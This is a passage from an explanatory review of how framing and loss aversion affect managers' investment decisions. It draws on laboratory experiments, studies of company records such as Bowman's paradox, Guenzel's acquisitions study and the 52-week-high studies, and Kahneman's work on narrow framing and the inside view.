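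The experiment with uncertain revenue and uncertain costs comes close to changing only the wording. In both versions, once a manager subtracts costs from revenue, the choice is between a certain profit of $325,000 and a gamble with the same possible profits and odds. But the risk comes from customer demand in one version and from the price of materials in the other, and a manager may trust one estimate more than the other. Of the five experiments, only the one with the $600,000 loss changes nothing but the wording.

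### One project, by its successes or its failures

Directors often must approve or reject a single proposal. An analyst can report that the project met its target in 55% of computer simulations, or that it missed in 45%. Psychologists call this choice of wording attribute framing, because it changes how one feature of an option sounds. In a well-known example, people who tasted beef rated it higher when the label said it was 75% lean than when it said 25% fat.

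Duchon, Dunegan and Barton applied the idea to research and development in 1989. People read about a research team's record, described in terms of either successes or failures, and then decided whether to give the team more money. They were more generous when the record was described in terms of successes.

In *Impact of Extreme Decisions and Extreme Probabilities on Attribute Framing Effects*, Kerler, Allport and Fleming (2015) gave 183 students, nearly all accounting majors, a more detailed case. A women's clothing manufacturer was considering a new line and had run 10,000 simulations of it. The students saw the company's targets and the average results for net present value, the time needed to recover the initial outlay, and the accounting rate of return. One group saw the percentage of simulations that met each target, and the other saw the percentage that missed it.

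| Project | Approved after seeing success rates | Approved after seeing failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| All three measures favorable | 82% | 56% |
| All three measures unfavorable | 33% | 18% |
| Mixed measures, with success rates of 10% or 90% | 72% | 40% |

These percentages leave out 20 students who chose the exact middle of the approval scale. Counting them as not approving cuts the gap for the favorable project from 26 points to 14, but hardly changes the gap for the mixed one. The gap for the unfavorable project could be due to chance.

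Kerler and colleagues conclude that wording matters even when the right decision is clear, but their favorable project was only slightly favorable, with 55% of simulations reaching the target for net present value. The mixed project provides stronger evidence. Its average net present value was positive even though only 10% of simulations met the target, so a risk-neutral manager would have approved it under either description, yet 60% of the students who saw failure rates rejected it.

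Talk of losses made Sullivan's managers bolder, while talk of failures made the accounting students more cautious. As with the two analysts' memos, the direction depends on which option sounds bad. The students' response can be explained without a change in their reference point, since a favorable word may simply bring favorable thoughts to mind. Averaging all studies of "negative framing" would partly cancel two real but opposite effects.

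A similar experiment by the same researchers suggests that people are not swayed by the wording when more is at stake. Kerler, Allport and Fleming (2012), in *Impact of Framed Information and Project Importance on Capital Budgeting Decisions*, tested 173 people and found that presenting the odds as success or failure rates changed decisions about a project of low importance but not one of high importance. Kerler, Fleming and Allport (2014), in *How Framed Information and Justification Impact Capital Budgeting Decisions*, studied 111 people and found that making people defend their decision didn't help. The importance result is only slightly reassuring for a board, because it came from a fictional case in which nobody had anything to lose.

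Inside a company, the person describing a project chooses the wording. *How decision preference impacts the use of persuasive communication frames in accounting* (2010) asked people to form a view of a project and pass the data to a superior. They worded the information differently depending on whether they had accepted or rejected the project. The analysts at the company with the lost customer may have done the same, in which case a director who notices the wording learns something about what each analyst thinks. Experiments remove that information by assigning the wording at random, so their results may not reflect how directors react to a memo from someone they know.

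### Targets and earlier results

A board's reference point may come from something other than the memo. Managers can have several in mind, and in *The Effect of Multiple Reference Points and Prior Gains and Losses*, Sullivan and Kida (1995) reported signs that managers consider both their current performance and a target.

This could weaken the effect of a description. Suppose a director gives equal weight to the $75 million forecast and last year's $100 million, whichever memo they read. If gains and losses have straight-line values, investing is better when

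½(7.5 − 5λ) + ½(−22.5λ) > ½(0) + ½(−25λ),

which is true for any λ below 3, compared with 1.5 for the forecast alone. A director with Tversky and Kahneman's λ of 2.25 would therefore invest if they also remembered last year's earnings. So a memo that stresses the forecast may have less influence on an experienced director, who already knows last year's figure, than on a student who knows only what the experimenter has written.

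A company's recent results may also affect how managers see an investment. Keasey and Moon (1996), in *Gambling with the House Money in Capital Expenditure Decisions*, found that earlier gains made people more willing to take risks with capital spending, which matches the house-money effect, but that earlier losses didn't make them more cautious. A risk-neutral manager would ignore both gains and losses unless they had changed what the company could afford. The experiment gives no reason to expect that losing a large customer would by itself make a board more cautious.

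### Training, experience and second thoughts

Business training doesn't seem to prevent framing effects. Harwood, Pate and Schneider (1991), in *Budgeting decisions as a function of framing*, tested 260 graduate business students, who took more risk in a budgeting decision when the wording changed from positive to negative. Neither specific training, work experience nor calculating the expected values had a significant effect on their decisions. The last result is less surprising if the options had about the same expected value, because the calculation would then give no reason to prefer one.

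Enslin, Hall and du Toit (2022) surveyed an international sample of practicing accountants for *The susceptibility of management accountants to framing bias*. They found framing effects about as common as in other groups, even though the accountants had an unusually strong preference for evidence over intuition.

Some framing effects are smaller in business settings. Enslin and colleagues describe a 1995 study by Sebora and Cornwall, who rewrote several classic framing problems for students of strategic management. In one problem, the wording makes an outcome look certain when it depends on an earlier event. When the decision was about an acquisition, 44% of the students showed the resulting bias, compared with 57% of people in Tversky and Kahneman's earlier work. When Sebora and Cornwall tested whether the students put equivalent sums of money into separate mental accounts, only 4% reversed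 their preference.

Results from public-sector experiments are similarly uneven. *Prospect Theory Goes Public* found that how outcomes were described influenced public employees' choices in all five experiments that varied the description. But *Loss aversion and risk propensity in public budgeting* (Litton, 2023) reported mixed results on whether wording changed the risks participants would take.

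Researchers disputed in the *Strategic Management Journal* whether more careful thinking removes the effect. In *Breaking the frame*, Hodgkinson, Bown and colleagues (1999) asked management students to draw a causal map, a diagram of the factors in a decision and how they affect one another, either before or after choosing. The wording influenced only the students who chose before drawing the map. The researchers then found the same pattern among senior managers who considered a case closely resembling a dilemma their own organization faced.

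Wright and Goodwin (2002), in *Eliminating a framing bias by using simple instructions to 'think harder'*, replied that the map was unnecessary. Telling students to think harder also removed the effect, and people with managerial experience didn't show it in the first place. Hodgkinson, Maule and colleagues (2002) defended both of their original conclusions in *Further reflections on the elimination of framing bias in strategic decision making*.

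The results for Sullivan's finance managers and the accountants in the 2022 survey suggest that experience is not enough to prevent the effect. But both sides of the dispute found that people could overcome it by thinking more before they chose. A board that discusses a proposal for an hour may therefore be less susceptible than a manager filling in a questionnaire, provided the discussion goes beyond the numbers in the memo.

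### Investors who ignored the description

Anat Bracha, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, expected wording to matter because interest rates in parts of Europe had fallen below zero. Prospect theory suggested that investors facing a certain loss at home might put too much money into riskier foreign assets. Bracha's 2016 working paper, *Investment Decisions and Negative Interest Rates*, tested this with 332 people in a laboratory at Harvard.

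In the main experiment, 264 participants divided a sum of money between a safe portfolio and a risky one. One group had $100 to invest. Their safe portfolio returned 5%, and their risky one had equal chances of returning 2%, 5% or 8%. The other group had $106. Their safe portfolio lost 1%, and their risky one had equal chances of losing 4%, losing 1% or gaining 2%. In both groups, a participant who put everything in the safe portfolio would end with about $105, and one who put everything in the risky portfolio would end with about $102, $105 or $108.

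On average, the group with positive returns put 48.5% of its money into the risky portfolio, and the group with negative returns put in 51.8%. A difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

Both portfolios had the same average return, so a risk-neutral person would not care how the money was divided. To test whether participants were close to risk-neutral, Bracha changed the safe return for 86 of them but not the risky portfolio.

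| Safe return, compared with the risky portfolio's average | Share in the risky portfolio, positive returns | Share in the risky portfolio, negative returns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points lower | 91% | 91% |
| 1 point lower | 75% | 79% |
| Equal | 50% | 55% |
| 1 point higher | 12% | 11% |
| 2 points higher | 2% | 1% |

People moved most of the money for a difference of about $1, whichever description they had read. They were slightly cautious, moving it a little more readily toward the safe portfolio than toward the risky one, but most of their decisions were close to those a risk-neutral manager would make. The later *Management Science* version of *Investment Decisions and Negative Interest Rates* also concludes that people mostly maximized their expected return.

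Several further checks gave much the same result. In one, 129 participants had already earned $20 or $24 in cash, which lay on the table in front of them. Those with $24 knew they could lose some of it, and most of them did lose some. They still put about as much into the risky portfolio as those with $20, and average shares ranged from 38% to 48% across the versions. In another, 114 people decided how to invest $1,000 or $1,060, with one chosen at random to be paid. The group facing losses took less risk than the group facing gains (49% compared with 60%), though the difference could be due to chance.

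### Why the managers reacted and the investors didn't

In Bracha's experiment, both versions of the instructions gave the same final amounts below the returns. Investing everything in the safe portfolio would yield $105, and investing everything in the risky one would yield $102, $105 or $108. Sullivan's managers read only about savings or only about losses, and had to work out for themselves where the division would end up.

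Showing final results is probably the most useful difference for a company, because it is easy to copy. A board that saw final earnings of $90 million, $65 million and $75 million next to each analyst's argument would be in a position closer to that of Bracha's investors. An experiment could test the explanation by giving managers Sullivan's problem with and without a line stating the division's final result.

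The size of the risks also matters, because diminishing sensitivity has little effect when the outcomes are close together. In one of Bracha's tests, people chose between a certain loss of 2% and equal chances of losing 1%, 2% or 3%. With about $100 at stake, Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 value function with unweighted odds makes the gamble equivalent to a certain loss of $1.98, two cents better than the certain option. In the matching test with gains, the gamble is about one cent worse than the certain option, and people are unlikely to notice either difference.

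Sullivan's outcomes were much further apart. By the same formula, the gamble on savings feels like saving $172,000 for certain, $28,000 less than the certain option. The gamble on losses feels like losing $378,000 for certain, $22,000 less than the certain loss. Prospect theory therefore predicts a large change in the managers' choices and almost no change in this test of Bracha's, so the investors' indifference to the wording is weak evidence against the theory.

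The main experiment has a different problem, which is that the version with negative returns included a possible gain, so loss aversion could also affect choices. For someone with straight-line values, the certain loss of $1 is worth −λ, and the equal chances of losing $4, losing $1 or gaining $2 are worth (2 − 5λ)/3. The risky portfolio is better only if λ is below 1. A loss-averse person should therefore put everything into the safe portfolio in this version, but has no reason to prefer either portfolio when every return is positive. Loss aversion thus predicts less risk taking with the negative returns, the opposite of what Bracha set out to find.

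Participants didn't do that either. The negative-returns group took slightly more risk, which counts against loss aversion more than against framing effects. The result for people who invested cash they had earned counts the same way, since their risky portfolio also mixed a gain with losses. This agrees with Ert and Erev's finding that loss aversion is weak when the stakes are small, but is harder to reconcile with the surveys in which most students were loss-averse.

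One test clearly goes against prospect theory's account of losses. Participants divided their money between a certain loss of 3% and a gamble with equal chances of losing 2%, 4% or 6%, which was worse on average. They put 11% of their money into the gamble, compared with 27% in the matching test with gains. If they had been eager to escape a certain loss, they should have put more into the gamble in the test with losses than in the one with gains.

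Other differences between the two studies explain less. Bracha's investors could split their money, while Sullivan's managers had to choose one option. When 45 of Bracha's participants had to choose a single portfolio, wording still made no significant difference, but with about 22 people in each group, the test could easily have missed an effect of 20 points. Real money can't fully explain the results, because the effect of wording was no larger in some decisions in Bracha's study that almost nobody expected to be paid for.

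In *Patently Risky*, a draft working paper by Hoffman, Schwartz and colleagues (2018), students and online workers chose between a certain sum and a gamble with fixed odds, and they took more risk when the gamble was an investment in an invention. Bracha's two groups both read about investing, so the word "invest" might have made them bolder too. But it would have affected both groups equally, so it can't explain why there was no gap between them.

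Toward the end of Bracha's experiment, 114 participants considered a company with 1,000 workers that was at risk of closing. One program would keep 400 jobs. The other had a one-third chance of keeping all 1,000 and a two-thirds chance of keeping none. When the text described the jobs kept, 8.5% chose the gamble, compared with 20% when it described layoffs. Most people preferred the certain program in both versions, as a risk-neutral person would, because the gamble keeps only 333 jobs on average. The difference between the versions amounts to only a few people and could be chance, but it suggests that the same people may react to wording in one task and ignore it in another.

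### How large framing effects usually are

More than 40 studies have reproduced the framing effect with versions of the disease problem, though its size varies a good deal. In 2014 the Many Labs project, which repeated well-known psychology experiments in 36 samples, tested the disease problem on more than 6,000 participants. It found an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, about half the original. An effect of 0.6 is roughly the difference between 37% and 63% of people choosing the gamble.

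Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis combined 230 results from 136 papers on all kinds of risky choice and found a smaller average framing effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. That is roughly the difference between 43% and 57% of people choosing the risky option. The effect varied widely between experimental designs. Sullivan's result for the $600,000 loss converts to about 0.9 standard deviations, but the sample of managers was so small that the true figure could be as low as 0.3.

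| Choice | Took the risk, positive description | Took the risk, negative description | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease problem, Tversky and Kahneman | 28% | 78% | +50 |
| $600,000 loss, Sullivan | 37% | 75% | +38 |
| Layoffs, Bracha | 8.5% | 20% | +11.5 |
| Portfolio of about $100, Bracha | 48.5% of money | 51.8% of money | +3 |
| Portfolio of about $1,000, Bracha | 60% of money | 49% of money | −11 |

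Bracha's main result is a gap of less than 0.1 standard deviations. Given the size of the sample, the true effect could be as large as 0.3, so the experiment rules out an effect as large as Sullivan's but can't quite rule out one of average size.

Wording accounts for some of this variation. In the disease problem, the gamble includes a chance that nobody will be saved, and people may be comparing "some saved" with "perhaps none saved" instead of weighing the numbers. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, repeated an experiment that tests this idea by leaving out part of the gamble's description. The idea might help explain Bracha's main result, since none of the returns in it was zero. It fits Sullivan's managers less well, because they gambled just as often when every possible outcome was a loss as when they might lose nothing.

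*A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) argues that framing effects come from adaptive ways of thinking and are not simply evidence of irrationality. Whatever their cause, even moderate effects on individuals can matter a great deal when a group votes. Suppose each of nine directors has a 37% chance of supporting a project after one description and a 63% chance after another, about the size of the effect in Many Labs. If they vote independently, the chance of a majority in favor rises from 21% to 79%. Real directors talk before they vote, however, and one of them may point out the other description.

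## What company records show

Company records show what managers do with real money, which most of the experiments could not. But they never show two boards making opposite decisions about the same project, at the same odds, after reading different memos. Researchers instead test whether decisions follow a number that should have no bearing on a project's future payoffs, such as last year's return or the price once paid for a business. Companies that differ in these numbers usually differ in other ways too, and the better studies account for this.

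### Bowman's paradox

In *A Risk/Return Paradox for Strategic Management*, Bowman (1980) compared the return on equity (after-tax profit divided by shareholders' equity) of 1,572 companies in 85 industries from 1968 to 1976. Bowman split the companies in each industry at the median, once by average return and once by how much their returns varied from year to year. If companies take risks only when they expect a reward, high returns should go with high variability. In 56 industries, the companies with higher returns had steadier returns. Only 21 industries showed the expected pattern, and eight were ties.

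This pattern does not contradict the capital asset pricing model, which concerns what investors earn at the market price of a share. Investors can bid up the shares of a steady, profitable company until new buyers earn only an ordinary return. The puzzle is why more profitable companies would also have steadier profits. Bowman thought good management might both raise and steady profits, and he also suggested that poor results might lead weak companies to make riskier commitments.

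Fiegenbaum and Thomas (1988) applied prospect theory to the second idea. If managers use a target return as their reference point, the reflection effect would lead them to seek risk when returns are below the target and avoid it when returns are above. By this account, the company that lost its large customer would take more risk because its managers would compare its earnings with last year's $100 million.

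However, the same pattern can appear when every company takes the same risk. Suppose that in any year a company has an 80% chance of a 12% return and a 20% chance of a 28% loss. Over five years, about a third of companies would have no bad year, so they would earn 12% every year. Another 41% would have one bad year, which would cut their average return to 4% and raise the standard deviation from zero to 16 percentage points. An analyst comparing the two groups would see the less profitable companies as riskier, although they had only been unlucky.

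Accounting returns do tend to be lopsided in this way, with occasional very bad years. *The risk-return paradox for strategic management* (2009) separated the effect of this lopsidedness from any true relationship and found that, on average, it accounts for most of Bowman's pattern. Ruefli (1990), in *Mean-Variance Approaches to Risk-Return Relationships in Strategy*, raised the more basic objection that measuring variability takes several years of data, during which the relationship between risk and return may itself shift. The calculation can't distinguish a stable relationship from such shifts. *Dynamic and risk measurement perspectives on Bowman's risk-return paradox for strategic management* (1986) found the pattern in the 1970s but not in every period.

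The rest of the pattern can be explained without assuming that managers gamble. *Why Are Firms with Lower Performance More Volatile and Unpredictable?* followed 2,681 US companies from 1980 to 2010 and found that negative economic shocks hit the weaker companies in an industry harder. The weaker companies' profits would therefore swing more even if all managers had the same attitude to risk. Denrell (2008), in *Organizational Risk Taking*, showed that a link between performance and risk taking can arise just because organizations avoid activities that have gone badly. Bowman's paradox is therefore poor evidence that managers follow reference points, though it prompted a useful search for better evidence.

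### After a missed target

Studying particular decisions avoids some of these problems, because a company chooses whether to build a factory but not how much its profits vary. In *Less Likely to Fail*, Audia and Greve (2006) examined factory expansion at 11 Japanese shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995. Shipyard machinery is specialized and hard to move, and the companies guaranteed lifetime employment, so they could not easily undo an expansion that turned out badly.

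Audia and Greve calculated a target for each company from its past returns. The best-fitting version gave about 90% of the weight to the latest year's return on equity, so the target was almost the same as the second analyst's reference point. They then examined how investment changed as returns fell further below the target.

The effect of missing a target depended on company size. When return on equity was ten percentage points below target, the estimates imply that the smallest company, with 538 employees, would have about 7% less machinery at the end of the year than if it had met the target, while the largest, with 78,104 employees, would have about 31% more. The effect changes from a decrease to an increase at roughly 1,600 employees, or at roughly 6,600 on a broader measure that includes other assets and the workforce. When return on assets is used instead of return on equity, the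 increase at the largest company could be due to chance.

Audia and Greve's explanation is that managers of large companies focus on the target they have missed, while managers of small ones focus on the point where the company would fail. The managers Laughhunn and colleagues studied had behaved like those at small companies when a loss was large enough to threaten bankruptcy. A risk-neutral manager of a small shipyard might also hold back from expanding, because expansion made interest payments take up more of a small company's cash but had no such effect on large companies.

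The large companies' behavior is consistent with wanting to recover a loss, but they may instead have found it easier to borrow when returns were low, or had more businesses in which to find good projects. Audia and Greve controlled for cash flow, orders and diversification, which weakens these explanations but doesn't rule them out. The sample also had only 11 companies, so a few very large ones have a lot of influence on the result. However, companies responded to their own past returns and not to the average return of the other shipbuilders, which favors a reference point because that average would have been at least as good a guide to the state of the market.

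Audia and Greve found six earlier studies. Four reported that companies took more risk as results fell below target, and two reported that they took less. *Understanding heterogeneity in the performance feedback-response relationship* later combined 259 results from 154 studies of how organizations respond to their performance, and found that the responses varied widely. It found stronger evidence that companies search for solutions after disappointing results than that they make changes. When a company's earnings fall below last year's, its board may therefore be more likely to ask for recovery plans than to approve one.

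### Why stopping feels like losing

A manager who stops a failing project has to accept the loss. Statman and Caldwell (1987), in *Applying Behavioral Finance to Capital Budgeting*, give the example of someone who has lost $2,000 in a business venture and can choose between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,000 or nothing. Taking the sure $1,000 is like closing a project and recovering some money, while taking the gamble is like continuing the project.

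Someone who treats the $2,000 as gone starts from zero, sees a certain gain of $1,000 or an even chance of gaining $2,000 or nothing, and, if cautious, takes the $1,000. Someone who still counts the $2,000 as part of an open account sees a certain loss of $1,000 or an even chance of losing $2,000 or breaking even. As with Sullivan's managers, diminishing sensitivity then favors the gamble and λ makes no difference.

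Under prospect theory alone, people would continue a project that is slightly worse than closing, but not a hopeless one. A risk-neutral person would continue only if the chance of recovering the money were above 50%. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 value function and unweighted odds, a person who still counted the old loss would continue at a chance as low as 46%, giving up at most about $87 of expected value.

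Statman and Caldwell also cite regret, which is stronger for the person who chose the project. In an experiment by Barry Staw, people playing executives invested $10 million of research money in one of two divisions and later had $20 million more to divide. They gave the most to a division that had done badly after they chose it themselves, and less if they believed a predecessor had chosen it. Staw had not told them what either division was likely to earn, so they may have thought the weak one needed the money more. Hoskin later gave people the expected cash flows and found that they still resisted stopping when stopping was the better choice by those figures.

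Statman and Caldwell's company cases are vivid but harder to interpret. In August 1982, finance executives at Shugart, a disk-drive maker, presented the case for dropping a product that was late and over budget, but the company continued with it into 1983. The head of marketing later said that continuing let the staff avoid having to "admit defeat". Lockheed ended its L-1011 airliner program in 1981, and its shares rose 18% the next day. Investors evidently thought stopping was better than what they had expected. Their reaction doesn't show that past spending had kept the program going, because managers may also have wanted to protect jobs or may have believed in the airliner. Case studies also rarely cover doomed projects that companies dropped on time.

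### A purchase price that changed by luck

To show that past spending itself affects a decision, a researcher needs companies that paid different amounts for reasons unrelated to how good their purchases were. An acquirer that willingly pays more probably expects more from the business, which is a good reason to keep it longer. Guenzel (2025) avoids this problem in *In Too Deep* by studying takeovers paid for with the acquirer's own shares.

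In many of these deals the two sides agree on a fixed number of shares, and the deal closes about 105 days later on average. For example, an acquirer might promise ten million shares worth $10 each, for a price of $100 million. If the stock market rises by 8.5% before the deal closes and the acquirer's shares rise by the same percentage, the price at closing is $108.5 million. The acquirer still hands over ten million shares, receives the same business, and has the same cash as before. The dollar price is higher only because the market rose after both sides signed.

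Guenzel's model shows how this could matter. A manager sells the business if

*X* + *Z* < *P* − κ*C*,

where *Z* is what the business is worth to any owner, *X* is the extra value or cost of having this particular owner, *P* is the sale price, *C* is what the company paid and κ (kappa) is how much each dollar paid hurts when the manager sells. Buyers pay *Z*, so the manager sells when *X* is below −κ*C*. For a manager who ignores past costs, κ is zero and the purchase price drops out. If κ were 0.05, the manager would keep a business that was worth up to $5 million more to someone else after paying $100 million for it, and up to $5.4 million more after paying $108.5 million.

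Guenzel searched news reports and company filings for US acquisitions since 1980, found 279 fixed-share deals in which the acquirer later sold the whole business, and matched them with similar acquisitions that companies had kept. The market movement for a deal at the upper quartile was 8.5 percentage points higher than for one at the lower quartile, and companies sold the business at a rate 8% to 9% lower. This is a relative change, so if 50 businesses would otherwise have been sold in some period, about four fewer would be.

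A rising market might affect later sales in some other way, for instance by making the acquirer richer. Guenzel therefore looked at deals that fixed the price in dollars and adjusted the number of shares. In these deals, market movements before completion should have the same side effects without changing the dollar cost, and they did not predict later sales. In the fixed-share deals, market movements after completion did not predict later sales either. The result also doesn't seem to arise because companies with doubts back out when the price rises, leaving only the promising deals. Acquirers rarely withdrew after market increases, and dropping the deals most likely to collapse left the result unchanged.

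The effect was 30% to 50% smaller once the chief executive who had made the acquisition had left. This is consistent with regret and personal responsibility, and difficult to explain by features of the business or its industry. The effect was no stronger among younger chief executives, even though they have more of their careers ahead of them and so more reason to hold on to an acquisition to protect their reputations.

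Of the company records, these come closest to showing one investment described in two ways, because the businesses and the shares handed over are the same and mainly the recorded price differs. But they concern whether to keep an investment, not whether to make one. They also don't measure loss aversion. Guenzel shows that diminishing sensitivity could produce the result, but so could a manager's wish not to contradict an earlier decision. A higher purchase price can also mean a larger reported loss when the company sells, which a manager might want to avoid. Guenzel could not estimate precisely how much the delays cost shareholders.

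*Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants made an investment and then decided whether to put in more. In contrast to Guenzel's result, they did not show the usual bias toward continuing. This may be because laboratory participants have no months-long public commitment to defend. If so, Guenzel's result may not carry over to small projects that nobody outside the company has heard of.

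### Last year's highest share price

Directors remember a company's highest share price of the past year, which newspapers print, even though it is weak evidence of what the company is worth today. In *The effect of reference point prices on mergers and acquisitions*, Baker, Pan and Wurgler (2012) found that bidders often offer exactly the target company's highest price of the past 13, 26, 39, 52 or 104 weeks. When the 52-week high was 10% higher, the premium that bidders offered over the current share price was 3.3% higher.

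The old high also mattered to sellers. Higher offers were more likely to succeed in general, but the chance of success jumped by a further 4.4% to 6.4% as soon as the offer passed the old high. If the shares had peaked at $50, an offer of $50.10 would be noticeably more likely to succeed than one of $49.90. For each 10% of premium that the old high explained, the bidder's shares did 2.45% worse when it announced the deal, which suggests that investors thought it was overpaying.

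A company's old peak may affect takeover offers partly because it shows what the company could be worth again under better managers, but this can't be the full explanation. Baker and colleagues tested it using the 52-week high of the whole stock market, which a change of managers can't bring back, and found that this high affected offers too.

Loss aversion is only one of the remaining explanations. Shareholders may see any price below the peak as a loss, but both sides may also start from the peak when they estimate the company's value, which would be a misjudgment rather than a dislike of losing. Directors may also fear that shareholders will sue if they accept less than the peak, while a higher price is easy to defend. The sudden jump in success fits such a defense, or a simple rule, better than it fits prospect theory's value function, which changes slope at the reference point but doesn't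 jump. Strong evidence shows that an old price influences multimillion-dollar deals, but the evidence that loss aversion is the reason is much weaker.

### Following people whose loss aversion is known

None of these studies measured anyone's loss aversion. Graham, Harvey and Puri did ask senior executives about their optimism, attitude to risk and dislike of sure losses, and reported in 2013 that chief executives' traits were related to their companies' policies and to their own pay. This doesn't show that the traits caused the policies. A board that wants the company to expand may look for a bold chief executive, and a company's debts and dividends often reflect decisions by people who left long ago.

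Fund managers are easier to study because a new one can replace most of a portfolio within months. For *Loss Averse Preferences, Performance, and Career Success of Institutional Investors*, Bodnaruk and Simonov wrote to 194 managers of Swedish mutual funds in March 2004 and used the answers of 68. They offered the managers an even chance of winning 30 kronor or losing 20 (about $3.75 and $2.50) in one question, and six such bets together in another.

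The single bet has the same proportions as the $10 million project when the project is measured from the forecast, and 51 of the 68 professionals refused it. The table shows the λ that each pattern of answers implies if value is linear and managers added up the results of the six bets. It also shows how many managers had lost their position by the end of 2012.

| Answer | Managers | Implied λ | Lost their position |
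|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted both offers | 17 | Below 1.5 | 1 (6%) |
| Refused only the single bet | 26 | 1.5 to 3.3 | 4 (15%) |
| Refused both offers | 25 | Above 3.3 | 9 (36%) |

The most loss-averse managers also ran funds that were less exposed to falling markets. The difference was 5% to 13% of the average exposure, after allowing for the type of fund, the company that ran it and its overall sensitivity to the market. Bodnaruk and Simonov estimate that this caution cost the funds 1.16% to 2.11% a year in risk-adjusted returns.

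The returns figure depends on an assumption that loss aversion affects performance only through exposure to falling markets. The job figures are simpler, and a gap as large as the one between 6% and 36% would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. But the job figures are based on ten people, and "lost their position" includes managers who moved to a smaller fund or left for personal reasons. Managers who were already doing badly in 2004 may also have been more nervous when they answered, in which case their poor results would explain their loss aversion, rather than the other way around.

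*Does loss aversion predict firm survival?*, a 2025 manuscript about 107 restaurants in Rotterdam and Utrecht, reports that those with loss-averse owners were less likely to close. In 2016, interviewers asked owners and general managers about imaginary business risks of €200,000, and the median loss-aversion coefficient (λ) was 1.57. By October 2021, 30 of the restaurants had closed, including 22% of those with a loss-averse owner and 42% of the others. The manuscript describes loss-averse owners as about two-thirds less likely to close, but these rates amount to a reduction of about half.

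Only about 28 owners were not loss-averse, and the gap has borderline statistical significance after adjusting for factors such as the owner's age and experience and the restaurant's size. The period also includes the covid-19 lockdowns, when the government supported businesses that stayed open on paper. Loss-averse owners may have kept more cash, cut costs faster or applied for more support. The manuscript makes no causal claim and includes the caveat that survival may not mean success, since some owners may have kept going when closing would have left them better off.

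Loss aversion could explain why owners keep their restaurants open, but only if their reference point is owning the restaurant. Suppose an owner who closes would gain other work worth *W* and lose a restaurant worth *L*. With that reference point, the owner will close only if *W* is greater than λ*L*, so stronger loss aversion (a larger λ) delays closing. If the owner's reference point is instead zero profit, and the owner sees another year as a gamble between profit and loss, a larger λ makes closing more attractive.

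## Judging projects one at a time or together

A large company approves or rejects dozens of projects a year. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that managers tend to treat each of these decisions as unique. They consider each project separately, so they don't notice how far gains on some projects will offset losses on others. Economists call this narrow framing, and it makes managers too timid. Managers also ignore the record of similar projects and predict results from the current plan, which makes their forecasts too optimistic.

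### Whether the two errors cancel out

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes a forecast of this kind. In the 1970s he led a team writing a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli schools. After a year of what felt like good progress, the members estimated how much longer they needed, and their answers centered on two years. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert in curriculum development, how similar teams had fared. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight. The members had taken an inside view, based on the details of their own project, and the expert's figures gave them an outside view, based on the results of similar projects.

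A company that is both timid and optimistic might take on close to the right number of projects, because timidity leads to too few and optimism to too many. In a 2011 passage quoted on the book-summary website Margin Notes, Kahneman suggested that optimism keeps people from being paralyzed by loss aversion, which in turn restrains their optimism.

For example, suppose a manager at the company that lost its large customer has a λ of 2, values gains and losses in proportion to their size, and measures results from the do-nothing forecast. This manager wants at least a 57% chance of success before spending $10 million to recover $25 million, although the project breaks even at 40%. Suppose also that the project team overstates every chance of success by ten percentage points.

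| True chance | Stated chance | Average gain ($ millions) | Decision with both errors | After correcting only the forecast | After correcting only loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 2.5 | Invest | Refuse | Invest |
| 45% | 55% | 1.25 | Refuse | Refuse | Invest |
| 35% | 45% | −1.25 | Refuse | Refuse | Invest |

With both loss aversion and faulty forecasts, the manager mistakenly refuses only the project with a 45% chance of success. If the company corrected only the forecasts, the manager would also wrongly refuse the project with a 50% chance. Correcting only the loss aversion would lead the manager to accept the 45% project, but also the one that loses money.

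More optimism wouldn't exactly offset loss aversion on every project. Overstating the chance of success by 17 percentage points would almost exactly offset this manager's loss aversion on the $10 million project. But for a long shot that costs $10 million and could return $100 million, the break-even chance is 10% and the manager requires at least 18%. With that much optimism, the manager would accept it even if its true chance were 2%, and would lose $8 million on average.

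Companies try to allow for optimism in forecasts. Rasmusen (1992) cites a survey in which finance officers at Fortune 500 companies said that forecasts were consistently too optimistic. The paper also cites interviews about energy-saving investments with twelve manufacturers, which required a return close to their cost of capital on large projects but a higher one on small projects. Decision-makers then made further adjustments in their heads.

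Raising the required return is a poor way to correct for optimism, because it reduces the value of later payments more than earlier ones. An increase from 10% to 15% takes 4% off the present value of a payment due in one year and 36% off one due in ten, even if the team has inflated both by the same amount. A company also has the least reason to worry about risk when projects are small.

In *Delusions of Success*, a comment on a later article by Lovallo and Kahneman, Flyvbjerg (2013) objected that they underrated one cause of optimism, the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get projects started. If proposers do this, the two errors make each other worse. A team that knows the board wants a 57% chance of success has a reason to report one, and a board that suspects this will require a higher chance. Honest teams then lose out because the board discounts their forecasts too.

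One remedy for optimism is reference class forecasting, in which planners start from the actual costs and results of similar past projects. *From Nobel Prize to project management* examines its first use in project management, for a tram line in Edinburgh. The method reduces guesswork in forecasts and leaves less room to manipulate them. But it doesn't reduce loss aversion, so a company that adopted it alone could refuse more good projects than before, as in the table. Kahneman advised combining this outside view with a risk policy that applies to every project.

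### Adding up the results

Narrow framing can cost a company money without making it safer. Rabin and Bazerman imagine an executive with two meetings in one morning. In the first, the executive can choose a certain profit of $70 million or a riskier version of the same project, with an even chance of $64 million or $78 million. The second meeting is about a $6 million investment with an even chance of returning $16 million or nothing. Many people would take the risk in the first meeting, where the company makes a large profit either way, and refuse it in the second.

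Those decisions leave the company with either $64 million or $78 million. Reversing them would leave it with $64 million or $80 million, which is better in the good case and the same in the bad one. A risk-neutral executive would take both risks, for an average of $73 million and a worst case of $58 million.

Loss aversion can produce the poor combination. If the executive measures results from zero profit, the first meeting involves no losses, so λ has no effect. In the second, a λ of 2 makes the possible $6 million loss weigh as much as a $12 million gain, which is more than the $10 million net gain the investment offers. If the executive added up the morning's results before judging them, every total would be a profit, and λ would make no difference in either meeting.

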